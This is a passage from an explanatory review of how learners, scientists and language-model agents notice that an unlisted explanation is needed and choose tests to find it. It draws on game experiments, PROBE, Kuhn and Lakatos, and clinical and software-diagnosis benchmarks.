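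Li and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to play the game. They trained some to imitate the reference policy. The others had to learn the policy only from how much each choice gained or lost. The table shows how many points per game each policy lost compared with the reference, averaged over 120 combinations of prices and game lengths.

| Policy | Average loss |
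|---|---|
| Transformers trained to imitate the reference | 0.04–0.05 |
| Transformer trained on gains and losses alone | 0.09 |
| Policy that only counts anomalies | 0.24 |
| Sequential test, threshold tuned for each combination | 0.42 |
| Sequential test, one threshold throughout | 1.19 |
| Never expanding or recording exceptions | 1.29 |
| Surprise at the last label, one threshold throughout | 2.31 |

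The sequential test, described earlier as a running contest with a flexible predictor, limits false alarms but does not account for the resources an expansion uses. With a single fixed threshold, it did only slightly better than never revising. A trigger based on surprise did much worse than never revising, because it kept using resources on expansions in response to noise.

The counting policy is especially relevant to missing explanations because it never considers an interval before expanding. It tracks how many positions have shown anomalies and how many of those anomalies recurred, and it still gets most of the benefit. So a system can reasonably decide to search before it has any idea what it will find. However, Li and colleagues calibrated this policy on 200,000 simulated games, which showed how much expanding tends to gain after each pattern of counts. A hospital would need a comparable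 record of past cases and their outcomes.

Even the reference policy, which considers intervals, usually expands long before it identifies the right one. In a set of 300 games with intervals, the typical gap was 13 to 17 rounds among games where it both expanded and identified the right interval.

The transformers had weaknesses too. The one trained on gains and losses alone recorded exceptions without expanding in only 9 percent of the games that contained exceptions, compared with 41 percent for the reference. None of the transformers learned to wait reliably for an informative label. At prices beyond those seen in training, they responded to price only about half as strongly as they should have.

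### Language models that notice but do not act

Li and colleagues also gave the game to thirteen language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo 3, Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 families. A prompt described the rules, the observations so far, the prices and the rounds left. The researchers measured the probability that each model assigned to each of the four actions as its next word. In a separate run on the same prompt, they asked which label the model expected at positions it had not seen.

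The models' predictions changed in response to the anomalies, but their decisions did not follow those changes. In the cases where the reference policy would expand, the predictions had moved towards the interval's labels 53 to 65 percent of the time. Yet in ten of the thirteen models, expanding was never the most probable action in any of those cases. The other three often favoured expanding, but did so about as often, or more often, when their predictions had not moved.

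The language models had detected that something was off, but they had not discovered the interval that would explain it, even implicitly. A learner that had discovered the interval would change its predictions only above the interval's upper end, where the two kinds of rule disagree. The language models also changed theirs well below that point, as if the threshold had moved or 0s had become more common everywhere.

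Several kinds of help did little to improve the models' decisions. When the prompt listed which observations the default predictor had got wrong and which errors had recurred, the models still did not expand where it would have helped. A full description of the four situations and their probabilities made most models more likely to expand, but just as likely when a threshold rule was correct. When only noise was present, the probability of expanding rose from 1.5 to 71 percent for Qwen 3 8B, a model the researchers added for some of the tests.

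The researchers then told the models the expected gain per round from expanding, so the models only had to multiply it by the number of rounds and compare the total with the charge for expanding. In the example history, the gain is 0.21 points per round, which adds up to 6.3 points over 30 rounds, more than the charge of 4, but only 2.1 over 10 rounds. All the models became more likely to expand as the stated gain rose, but eleven of them took almost no account of the charge or the number of rounds.

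Reasoning before answering fixed this second problem. Three models that wrote out their reasoning gave the price and the number of remaining rounds about the right weight relative to the stated gain. Their sensitivity was 0.85 to 1.12 for price and 0.74 to 1.24 for the number of rounds, where the reference scores 1.

Reasoning did not enable a model to estimate the gain itself. Only Qwen 3 8B finished its reasoning when given only the observations, typically after about 14,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In games with an interval, it favoured expanding in 18 of 228 cases (8 percent), compared with 53 percent for the reference. When a threshold rule was correct and the observations were otherwise the same, it favoured expanding in 8 of 229 cases (3 percent). The words "interval" and "block" appeared in fewer than 1 percent of its reasoning texts, so it seems to have hardly ever formulated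 the kind of rule that was missing.

That result comes from one small model, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. OLMo models with 32 billion parameters weighed a stated gain somewhat better without reasoning, but their decisions still barely responded to the observations.

### What further training changes

A model may be slow to consider an unlisted explanation because it has learned that such cases are rare, or because it needs too much evidence before it switches. Li and colleagues tried to separate these causes by further training small transformers that only predicted labels. Half of the training runs contained no games with intervals. Independently of that, half replaced the logarithmic score with a reward equal to the probability the model gave to the observed label, which encourages extreme predictions.

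Removing the intervals lowered the probability that the transformers gave to an interval at the start of a game from 25 percent to about 1 in 25 million, judging by their predictions. In games with an interval, they then adopted its predictions seven rounds later than an ideal learner that started at 25 percent, but no later than one that started at the lower probability. The new reward made their predictions eight to ten times more extreme, measured in log-odds, but left the assumed frequency of intervals unchanged. Neither change made the transformers need more evidence to switch than their own assumptions justified.

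The lost behaviour was also easy to recover. After 20,000 steps had suppressed the transformers' earlier predictions, a probe could still read the evidence for an interval from their internal activations, and a few hundred steps of the original training restored the predictions. In two larger language models, a shorter training run without intervals only halved the assumed frequency, and these models also showed no sign of requiring stronger evidence. So a model may be slow to adopt a new explanation because the listed ones were nearly always enough in its training data, and slowness alone does not show that it is stubborn.

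The game's simplicity makes these measurements possible but limits what they imply for practice. Only one kind of rule is missing, expanding always gives the learner access to it, and the learner knows in advance what expanding will require. A doctor who orders a wider investigation does not know whether it will find anything, and may not know what it will require.

### A fixed threshold for people

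In some accounts of human behaviour, people switch when the evidence reaches a fixed level. Collins and Koechlin (2012) describe one such account, called PROBE, in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*. It deals with strategies for acting, such as which button to press for each symbol, but the problem has the same form as choosing among explanations. A person tracks the probability that each of a few known strategies suits the present situation. If one strategy's probability is above 50 percent, the person uses it. If none is, the person creates a new strategy, partly by recombining old ones from memory, and tries it out.

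The new strategy is provisional. Its reliability starts at one third or less and improves as the person learns. If its reliability passes 50 percent before that of any older strategy, the person keeps it. If an older strategy passes 50 percent first, the person drops the new one and returns to the older one. The model judges whether any known strategy fits by comparing them with random guessing, which treats every outcome as equally likely. This resembles Sherlock's convention for an unknown fault.

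In Collins and Koechlin's first experiment, 22 people saw one of three digits at a time and pressed one of four buttons. The right button for each digit earned a reward 90 percent of the time, and the others 10 percent. Every 36 to 54 trials, the right button for every digit changed without warning. In one session, each new set of digit-button pairings was unfamiliar, while in the other, the same three sets kept returning. Within about 30 trials of each change, people chose the right button about 90 percent of the time, and they recovered faster when the set was familiar. PROBE matched their choices better than three other models, and it fitted best when it tracked about three strategies at once. A second experiment with 49 people gave similar results.

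PROBE treats being undecided among several good options the same as having no good option. If two known strategies are each 45 percent likely to be right, neither passes the threshold, so the model tries a new one, although there is only a 10 percent chance that neither fits. A rival model created a new strategy only when every known one did worse than guessing, and it matched people's behaviour less well. Trying something new while undecided may be sensible when it takes little effort and is reversible. PROBE keeps track of the old strategies during the trial and can return to them, unlike the anaesthesia residents who jumped between diagnoses without testing them.

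Li and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold is correct for only one ratio of the penalty for expanding to the remaining time. With the values of D and d used earlier, expanding whenever p exceeds one half is correct if the penalty is 0.2 per remaining step, for instance a penalty of 4 with 20 steps left. For the same penalty, this threshold is too low when fewer steps remain and too high when more remain. The button experiments cannot show whether people adjust for this, because the intervals between changes were similar throughout and people who tried a new strategy lost little more than a few rewards.

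### Repairing a theory or replacing it

Scientists face a similar choice when observations conflict with an established theory. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes several cases, including Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun and planets moved around the earth on combinations of circles. When a prediction was slightly off, astronomers could correct it by adjusting the circles. But over the centuries, the system's complexity grew much faster than its accuracy, and correcting one error tended to produce another elsewhere.

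Chemists did something similar in the eighteenth century, when most of them believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston. Metals should then have become lighter when roasted, but many became heavier. Some chemists proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, and others that something else entered the metal as the phlogiston left. By the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the theory as chemists studying gases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a crisis, in Kuhn's sense, begins when scientists lose confidence that their framework can solve its most worrying puzzles. Kuhn thought this failure usually comes before the search for a new theory.

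An alternative can be available long before it seems worth pursuing. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the earth moves around the sun. Kuhn argues that astronomers had little reason to take up the idea, because the earth-centred system then had no problems that a sun-centred one would have solved. In terms of the formula, D looked close to zero.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos was more sympathetic to repairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes his view that scientists protect a "hard core" of central claims by changing the auxiliary assumptions around it. This can be reasonable even when predictions fail. If the earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly during the year. The theory was right, but telescopes were not good enough to detect the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus.

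Lakatos called a research programme *progressive* if its repairs lead to new predictions that come true, and *degenerating* if the repairs only explain away each failure afterwards or their new predictions keep failing. Li and colleagues compare this to their game, where each recorded exception accounts for one position and predicts nothing about the others, while a new rule predicts labels nobody has seen. They limit the comparison to a single learner who pays for access to existing rules. Scientists in a crisis have no such rules available, and they cannot know in advance whether a better theory exists.

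Mercury's orbit shows how hard it can be to judge when to switch theories. Newton's theory could explain a shift in the orbit only if an unseen body was pulling on the planet, and astronomers found no such body. They kept the theory for decades, until Einstein's replaced it. Lakatos thought they were right to keep it, even though it turned out to be wrong. According to the encyclopedia, it is less clear whether he thought scientists should also keep a degenerating programme when nothing better is available. The search for an alternative doesn't depend on the answer, because astronomers could keep calculating with Newton's equations while they searched.

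## Choosing the next question or test

When a system investigates further, the usual rule is to choose the question or measurement expected to reduce uncertainty the most. This works well when the right explanation is on the list, but otherwise it can lead the system away from the one observation that would show that the list is incomplete.

### Expected information gain

The *expected information gain* of a question is the present entropy minus the average entropy that will remain after the answer:

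gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer).

H is the entropy in bits, and the sum covers every possible answer, weighted by how probable the system thinks it is.

For the invented patient, Bayes' rule on the closed list gave A 88.6 percent, B 10.1 percent and C 1.3 percent, an entropy of 0.57 bits. Suppose a perfect test for A is positive in every patient with A and negative in everyone else. A positive result has a probability of 88.6 percent and would leave no uncertainty. A negative result would leave B at 89 percent and C at 11 percent, an entropy of 0.50 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.114 × 0.50, or about 0.06 bits, so the expected gain is 0.51 bits. Perfect tests for B and C would gain 0.47 and 0.10 bits, so the test for A has the highest expected information gain.

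If the patient has the unlisted disease D, the test comes back negative. This correctly rules out A, but a system using the closed list then assigns B a probability of 89 percent, although B made the original findings even less probable than A did. The system has replaced one wrong diagnosis with another and is just as confident as before. If the list includes the catch-all hypothesis from the earlier example, the negative result raises the probability of "something else" from 56 to 92 percent. This conclusion is better, but neither result of this test could identify D.

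The rule also gives no value to a test whose results are equally probable under A, B and C. Suppose a blood test is abnormal in 5 percent of patients with each disease. On the closed list, neither result would change any probability, so the expected gain is zero. Now suppose the list has a catch-all, and half of patients with unlisted diseases have an abnormal result (a made-up figure). The expected gain becomes 0.20 bits, and an abnormal result raises the probability of "something else" to 93 percent. A test that cannot separate the listed diagnoses may therefore be worth doing, because a surprising result counts against all of them at once.

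This calculation does not work for an open question, such as "What else changed before you became ill?", because nobody can list all the possible answers in advance and assign them probabilities. But the answer may suggest a new explanation as well as provide evidence, so open questions are most useful when A, B and C all fit badly.

### The experiment a system never runs

For the case mentioned earlier, *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* proves that a system can follow the information-gain rule forever without finding its own mistake. The system can run either of two experiments. According to its theory, the first measures an unknown quantity θ with random error, and the second gives zero plus random error. The theory is right about the first experiment, but the second gives results with a nonzero average, Δ.

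The system chooses experiments to learn about θ. If its remaining uncertainty about θ has variance v, and the random error has variance σ², another run of the first experiment gains

½ × log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits.

If v starts out equal to σ², the first run gains 0.50 bits. After nine runs, v is a tenth of σ² and the next run gains 0.07 bits. After 99 runs, the next gains 0.007 bits. The gain never reaches zero, whereas the gain from the second experiment is exactly zero because the theory treats its result as unrelated to θ. The system therefore always runs the first experiment and never observes Δ.

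A statistical test for misfit would not help because all the results so far agree with the theory. A single run of the second experiment could reveal the error if Δ were much larger than the random error.

Sometimes a system can reject a theory only by combining two experiments. Suppose that, under the theory, two instruments measure the same unknown quantity, but their true averages differ by twice the standard deviation of the random error. Results from either instrument alone fit the theory, because the system can adjust its estimate of the quantity to match them, but no single estimate fits both. If a share w of the measurements comes from the first instrument, the average evidence against the theory is 2w(1 − w) per measurement, in natural-logarithm units. This is zero if the system uses only one instrument and highest, at 0.5, if it divides its measurements equally. Reaching the earlier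 threshold of 20 would then take about six measurements under ideal conditions. In simulations, rejecting a theory took 12 to 28 percent more measurements than this kind of calculation gives.

The same paper compared ways of choosing experiments on 400 simulated physical systems, with a limit of 32 experiments per system. Spreading the experiments evenly led to the correct theory in 47 percent of systems. Choosing experiments on which the candidate theories disagreed raised this to 58 percent. The full method, which chooses each experiment together with a possible change to the theory, reached 89.5 percent. Looking for disagreement is therefore useful, but candidates that all omit the same mechanism may agree on a wrong prediction.

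### Recognising useful evidence and asking for it

A language model may fail to request evidence that it could identify as useful if shown it. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek V3.2 on 181 medical cases that could be diagnosed correctly from the complete record. In one condition, the model started with a brief description and requested facts one at a time. In the other, it saw the whole record except the diagnosis and ranked the facts by usefulness. A new call to the model then diagnosed the case from only the highest-ranked facts.

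| Requests, or facts chosen in hindsight | Accuracy when requesting facts | Accuracy with facts chosen in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 42.0% | 75.7% |
| 12 | 52.5% | 77.3% |

About 25 percent of requests repeated a fact the model already had, and 16 percent matched nothing in the record, so three requests yielded only about two new facts on average. But when Ling gave the hindsight condition the same number of facts, its accuracy was still 63 percent, compared with 33 percent when the model made its own requests. Most of the gap therefore came from which facts the model obtained. In 65 percent of cases, the model had not obtained the fact it ranked first in hindsight even after six requests.

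In 33 cases where the researcher could compare several positions and times, adding that fact to an incorrect diagnosis produced a correction 39 percentage points more often than adding a control fact did. Offering a menu of possible requests, with the results hidden, did not improve accuracy. In the 120 cases compared, accuracy after three requests was 31.7 percent both with the menu and with free-form requests.

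No doctor could be expected to match the hindsight results, because a test's value depends partly on whether its result is abnormal, and nobody knows that beforehand. Ling acknowledges that some of the gap may be unavoidable.

The best next step after an unproductive request seemed to depend on why it failed. After a repeated request, the next one found something new 50 percent of the time if the model switched to another category of information, and 17 percent if it did not. After a request that matched nothing, the next one found something new 28 percent of the time if the model switched and 65 percent if it did not. These are correlations, but they make sense, because a repeat may mean that the model has nothing new to request in that category, while a miss may only mean that it named the wrong item.

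The experiment also shows that a question can change a system's probabilities a lot without moving them much toward the correct answer. Over the first three steps, facts the model requested changed its probabilities almost as much as facts chosen in hindsight. But the requested facts raised the probability of the correct diagnosis by only 8 percentage points, compared with 30 for the facts chosen in hindsight.

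### Stopping before the evidence is in

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) studied how models gather evidence over a longer case. Its test, OncoRounds, has 20 complex blood-cancer cases, each with three rounds that run from the first appointment to a long-term treatment plan. In each round, a model requests information one item at a time, then gives a diagnosis, alternatives and a treatment recommendation.

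Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 32 models, at 68.1 percent overall. Models obtained about 57 percent of the available data in each of the first two rounds, but only 26 percent in the third, when they made fewer than two requests on average and often left genetic results unread. Models that obtained more of the data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). This does not prove that asking more would have raised the scores, because a stronger model may be better at both asking questions and interpreting the answers.

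Early errors often persisted. In 323 attempts, the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly correct, and in 212 of those (66 percent) the diagnosis was still not fully correct in the third round. This is partly because the scoring required more precise diagnoses as the case went on. About half of the diagnoses that were correct at first also lost full marks by the end, mostly because models named the right disease but not its exact subtype. Models differed greatly in how often they corrected early errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

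These gaps were hard to see from the models' explanations. Braitsch and colleagues scored the models' reasoning texts on a rubric for clinical reasoning, and 91 percent met a threshold for high quality. An explanation can make sense given the available results and still omit a test that would have changed the diagnosis.

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, isolated the decision to stop gathering evidence. They turned 1,050 published cases into sequences of about 26 findings. After each finding, a model could wait for the next one or commit to one of ten diagnoses. Three other language models had marked the earliest point at which the evidence ruled out the nine wrong diagnoses. On average, this point came after 21 findings.

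The nine tested models answered before this point in 16 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. To see whether the models lacked medical knowledge, Feng and colleagues took the cases where an early answer was wrong and showed the same model the findings up to the marked point. The model then ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49 to 78 percent of these cases. The researchers also reran every case that a model had answered early, this time blocking answers until the marked point, and accuracy on those cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. The models often had enough medical knowledge to reach the right diagnosis but answered before they had the necessary evidence.

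Reasoning before each answer made this problem worse, although it had helped models weigh costs in the game with sixteen positions. With reasoning turned on, all seven models tested answered early in at least 94 percent of cases. DeepSeek V4 Flash's early-answer rate rose from 25 to 97 percent, and its accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5 to 28.5 percent.

A model can also withhold a diagnosis too often. Claude Opus 4.8 gave none in 60 percent of cases, which kept its accuracy at 34 percent. Feng and colleagues then built a program that controls when a model may answer. The program supplies notes on how to distinguish similar diseases, and a separate call to the model reviews each proposed diagnosis and must quote findings that support it. Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 points across five models, and Opus 4.8 reached 85 percent. On a sample of 200 cases, removing the notes lowered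 accuracy by 9 to 14.5 points. Removing the reviewer lowered it less for four of the five models and by the same amount for the fifth. The benefit of the notes fits the earlier evidence from Brazilian residents that knowing which findings distinguish similar diseases protects against misleading clues.

However, the right diagnosis was always among the ten options, and the models could not choose which finding came next. They were told to answer once the evidence had ruled out every other option. If the right diagnosis were not on the list, this approach would select whichever wrong option remained last, so better timing alone would not solve the problem of a missing explanation.

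### Looking for support instead of a contradiction

In software diagnosis, the choice of tool can encourage a system to defend a wrong answer. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on 375 faults deliberately introduced into three microservice systems. Some tools retrieved raw measurements, some looked for unusual readings, and others ranked possible causes.

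An agent based on Qwen3.7-Plus used a tool that collected observations supporting whatever cause the agent named. In 83 percent of the calls where the agent named a wrong cause, it kept that cause. For almost any explanation, a large system usually contains some unusual reading that appears to support it, so finding one is weak evidence.

In 84 to 95 percent of the runs where the agent blamed the wrong service, the true cause had appeared somewhere in its reasoning or tool requests. In one case, the fault was a delay in a train-ticket system's authentication service. A ranking tool put that service first, but another tool found that the payment service had the most unusual memory readings. The agent saw no processor or memory problem in the authentication service, dismissed its slow responses as a side effect, and blamed the payment service.

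Extra evidence of this kind could make the agent less accurate. With only the tools that ranked causes, the agent identified the faulty service in 82.8 percent of runs. Adding the tools that looked for unusual readings lowered this to 78.2 percent, mainly because the agent more often abandoned a correct recommendation. Luo and colleagues suggest building tools that look for evidence against an explanation, or that rank evidence by how well it separates one explanation from another, but they did not test such tools.

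Tools that seek contrary evidence would help most when the agent has already considered the right cause. In the largest system, with 64 services, an agent with access only to raw measurements never considered the true cause in 30 percent of runs. In those runs, it needed a wider range of candidates before a more discriminating test could be useful. Adding tools that ranked causes helped reduce the share of such runs to about 4 percent.

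### Systems built to ask

Microsoft's MAI-DxO (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*) combines several of these ideas by having one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses. Another chooses up to three tests that best separate them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and for tests that could disprove it. A fourth questions expensive tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis.

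The researchers built a test from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each begins with a few sentences about the patient. Another language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or program asks for it. If someone orders a test that is missing from the file, this model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" had given away which tests were relevant. The cost of a case includes $300 per visit and the price of the tests at a large American health system.

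| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels using o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The clearest benefit over o3 alone is the lower cost. With no budget limit, a single panel cost about 40 percent less and was 3.3 points more accurate, though the difference in accuracy was not significant. Combining several panels improved accuracy significantly but cost nearly as much as using o3 alone.

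The comparison with physicians is less informative than the fourfold difference in accuracy suggests. The physicians were generalists, who might refer cases like these to a specialist. They could not use search engines, reference works or language models, and they attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the figures for the AI systems cover all 304. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test could not measure how often a system finds a disease that is not there.

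One case shows how considering more explanations can lead to a better question. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by drinking hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a total cost of $3,431. The MAI-DxO panel considered that the patient might have been exposed to something toxic in the hospital. It asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test supported the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

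The test gives less credit for open questions because the model with the case file refuses vague or overly broad requests. This prevents a system from asking for everything, but it makes the test a poor measure of whether the system can learn something it had no particular reason to ask about.

*GraphDx* (2026) tries another way to reduce unnecessary testing. It uses a language model to build a map of diseases, findings and tests, then a fixed scoring procedure to choose the next step. It raised the success rate from 50–68 percent to 79–93 percent and cut test costs by 20 to 54 percent across two sets of cases and three language models. The gain depends on the map, and a disease missing from it would presumably remain hard to find.

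Training one model to choose tests may work better than having several models debate. *CDPR* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that averaged 47.4 percent accuracy across three sets of hospital cases, compared with 45.3 percent for the much larger GPT-5.4, and had the lowest examination costs of the systems tested. In this comparison, debates among models raised costs because the models tended to request more confirmatory tests each round. MAI-DxO's debates lowered costs, perhaps because one of its roles is to object to expensive tests. MAI-DxO was tested on different cases, so its accuracy can't be compared with that of the CDPR model.

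Some designs restrict both the tests and the answers. *SCOPE-AD* (2026) plans which examinations to order for suspected Alzheimer's disease, weighing their cost and feasibility, and chooses among normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. A patient with another form of dementia would still receive one of those three answers. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) also chooses from a fixed set of evidence, and criticises systems such as MAI-DxO because their free-form requests are harder for clinicians to audit. A fixed set of options makes a system's choices easier to check, but it would have helped the patient who drank hand sanitizer only if someone had thought to include a question about that.

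## Producing explanations that were not on the list

Once the invented patient's findings have made "something else" the most probable diagnosis, somebody still has to identify a particular disease D before anyone can test for it or treat it. A program can build a new explanation from known parts, look one up in a larger collection, or learn one from a person.

### Changing a theory one part at a time

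*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* describes a program that produces new theories by editing its current one. The theories are equations for how a simulated system changes over time. The program has a library of six kinds of edit. An edit can make two quantities interact, make a response level off, add an outside force, make the system depend on its own past, add a hidden quantity, or change how an instrument's readings relate to what it measures. The program can combine up to three edits.

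Suppose that a drug's effect at dose x is 10x/(10 + x), so it levels off at high doses, but the current theory is a straight line. At doses of 0.5 and 1, the true effects are 0.48 and 0.91, and a line with a slope of 0.92 predicts 0.46 and 0.92. Noisy measurements at these doses would hardly ever reveal the error. At a dose of 10, the line predicts 9.2 and the true effect is 5. A researcher who had not thought of levelling off would have little reason to try the high dose, and without the high dose there is little evidence for levelling off. The method therefore chooses the edit and the experiment together:

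1. It proposes 16 edits and works out what each edited theory would predict, given the results so far.
2. For each edit, it considers 32 possible experiments and calculates how far the edited theory's predictions are from the nearest ones the current theory could make.
3. It runs the experiment from a high-scoring pair, after also weighing the experiment's cost and the edit's complexity.
4. It updates the ratio R from the sequential test described earlier, with the edited theory's predictions in the numerator.
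5. It keeps the current theory until R passes the threshold.
6. If R passes the threshold, it adopts an edited theory that the evidence supports. If no edit has enough support, it reports that the library is insufficient.

In step 2, the current theory has to use the same slope at every dose. If the slope could change from dose to dose, a slope of 0.5 would fit the result at dose 10 perfectly, and the line would never look wrong. When the scoring allowed this, the method found the correct theory in 70.5 percent of systems instead of 89.5 percent.

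The strongest competing method, which used the same test to reject theories but chose edits and experiments separately, succeeded on 79.5 percent of the same 400 systems. This was 10 points below the joint method with 32 experiments allowed. The gap grew to 13 points with a limit of 8 experiments and shrank to 7 with a limit of 64, so choosing edits and experiments together matters most when experiments are scarce. On 123 systems from two public collections of equations, the joint method recovered 88 and the competing method recovered 72.

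The researchers also built 200 systems with mechanisms that no edit in the library could express, such as sudden switching between two kinds of behaviour.

| Method | Rejected the current theory | Reported an insufficient library | Accepted a wrong theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and experiment chosen together | 92.5% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
| Edit and experiment chosen separately | 88.0% | 70.0% | 14.0% |
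| Experiments spread evenly | 69.0% | 42.0% | 31.0% |

The first two methods rejected the current theory almost equally often, but the one that chose separately was more likely to choose a wrong replacement. Even the best method can only report that the library's six kinds of edit are insufficient. It cannot add a new kind.

### Writing the whole theory

A language model can produce new explanations without a list of edits. In *UNSATZ*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) had nine models investigate 80 simulated systems, called worlds, and write each theory as a short program. A generator creates the program behind each world, so the models cannot have read about that world before. In one ecology world, the model can measure two populations, and its instructions mention only that resource conditions may matter. The world has two hidden resources, each of which feeds one population and is depleted by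 the other.

The model runs experiments within a limited budget and proposes programs, and a separate tool finds the numbers that make each program fit best. Hidden tests check the final program's predictions for conditions outside the usual range, for interventions and for much longer runs. In worlds without randomness, the average error in each group of tests must be less than a tenth of the system's variation. A program that differs from the hidden one still passes if it predicts well enough.

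GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and no other model solved more than 24. When models failed, they usually had enough data but lacked the right theory. In 268 of the 490 failures, the researchers could pass the tests by taking the hidden program with its numbers left blank and fitting it to the results of the model's experiments. In another 180, this worked only when the fitting started from the true numbers. In the remaining 42, the data could not determine the numbers.

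The models usually failed even when they knew which quantities mattered. When four models tried 18 worlds again with every hidden quantity now measured, their successes rose only from 8 to 17 out of 72. In a network of twelve nodes, GPT 6 Astra and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash both found all sixteen connections. GPT passed, having assumed that one node's influence on another levels off. DeepSeek assumed that the influence is linear, and its error was ten times as large as GPT's.

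Models solved a new world more often when they started with a correct program for a related one (15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 without one). When the researchers replaced the mechanism that the two worlds shared, the difference nearly vanished (2 of 42 and 1 of 64). Past cases can therefore supply useful hypotheses, but only if somebody understood them correctly. Models that started with a program from a failed investigation solved the related world in 1 of 29 attempts.

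### Searching what remains unexplained

Several causes may act at once, and the strongest can distract from the others. HypAgent, a program described in *Searching for What Matters* (2026), subtracts each effect it has accepted and then searches what is left.

In each round, a language model suggests variables that might influence an outcome, such as whether a customer leaves a shop. The program measures how much of the remaining variation each variable explains in a sample of the data, and picks the best. It then uses the full dataset to check where the effect holds, whether it depends on another variable, and whether some other variable accounts for it. If the claim passes these checks, the program fits a simple model to all the claims accepted so far. The next round tries to explain the differences between this model's predictions and the real outcomes. For example, once the program has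 accounted for customers who leave after a long time without buying, it may detect a weaker effect of slow deliveries. However, accepting a wrong claim can also remove variation that the right one would have explained.

The same paper introduces a benchmark, OpenHypBench, with 351 planted effects in 15 simulated datasets of 1 to 10 million rows. A system receives the data and the name of the outcome, but not the number of effects or the variables involved. To check a claim, the evaluator changes the relevant variable in the hidden simulation and measures the result. The claim must have the right form, direction and conditions, and a size within 10 percent of the true effect.

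HypAgent recovered 51 percent of the planted effects, and 47 percent of its distinct claims were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.49, compared with 0.35 for the best alternative, the coding agent Claude Code. All the language-model systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher. Without the subtraction step, HypAgent made 69 percent more duplicate claims and its F1 fell by 0.13.

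HypAgent missed 172 effects. In 53 cases it never identified the relevant variable. In the other 119 it identified the variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong. Similarly, the models in the study by Ji and colleagues often identified what to include in a theory but not how the parts worked together.

### Analysts who work separately

To find faults in driverless mining trucks, Seegers and colleagues give several language-model analysts different methods, which widens the range of hypotheses. One works backwards from the symptom through everything that could have produced it. Another compares where the problem occurred with where it could have occurred but did not. Others trace messages through the software or look for recent changes to the code. If the person who reported the incident suggested a cause, only one analyst, working in a separate session, sees the suggestion.

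The reason for this separation is a finding from *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of 48,000 simulated diagnoses. According to Seegers and colleagues, it found that agents rarely abandoned an early theory or a hint in their instructions, even when later results contradicted it.

One incident shows why this can matter. A truck stopped at the edge of a ramp with a forbidden drop beyond it, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. Its speed had briefly exceeded the limit, so the person who reported the incident blamed the speed control. A single agent that saw this theory proposed three causes, all related to speed or braking, and all were wrong. An analyst who knew about the speeding but not the theory found that the truck looks for undrivable ground only when it is moving below a certain speed, so the speeding had switched this search off.

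The top three hypotheses included the faulty file in ten of twelve incidents, compared with eight for the single agent, a difference that could easily be chance. The typical cost rose from $0.94 to $8.69 per incident. The ranking also favours hypotheses that several analysts reach independently, which works against unusual ones. The correct explanation of the ramp incident came from one analyst and ranked third. In another incident, only the analyst who saw the reporter's theory found the cause, so discarding such theories would also be a mistake. All the analysts used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 5, so working separately could not give them knowledge the model lacked.

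It is unclear whether established analytic methods help language models in general. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases from research papers, financial reports, software failures and accident investigations. Nothing was planted in the cases, which a language model made by removing the conclusions from finished documents and keeping the facts. The models under test had to propose hypotheses worth investigating. A judge model compared their proposals in pairs, using criteria such as how well they were grounded in the facts and, where several hypotheses were allowed, how varied they were.

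Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked highest, ahead of the hypotheses taken from the original documents. Giving models twelve techniques from intelligence analysis raised the rating of Kimi K2.5 by 88 points and lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6 by nearly 60, on a scale where about 360 points separated the best model from the worst. The techniques did harm partly by shrinking the set of candidates. Human experts ranked the models almost exactly as the judge did overall, although they agreed less on biomedical cases. But the judge only assesses how promising a hypothesis looks, so a high rating does not show that a model would find the true explanation.

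### Retrieving rare diseases

In medicine, the missing explanation is often in a textbook or database, but the doctor hasn't thought of it. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes the aim of such diagnostic systems as suggesting conditions beyond a physician's usual training and experience.

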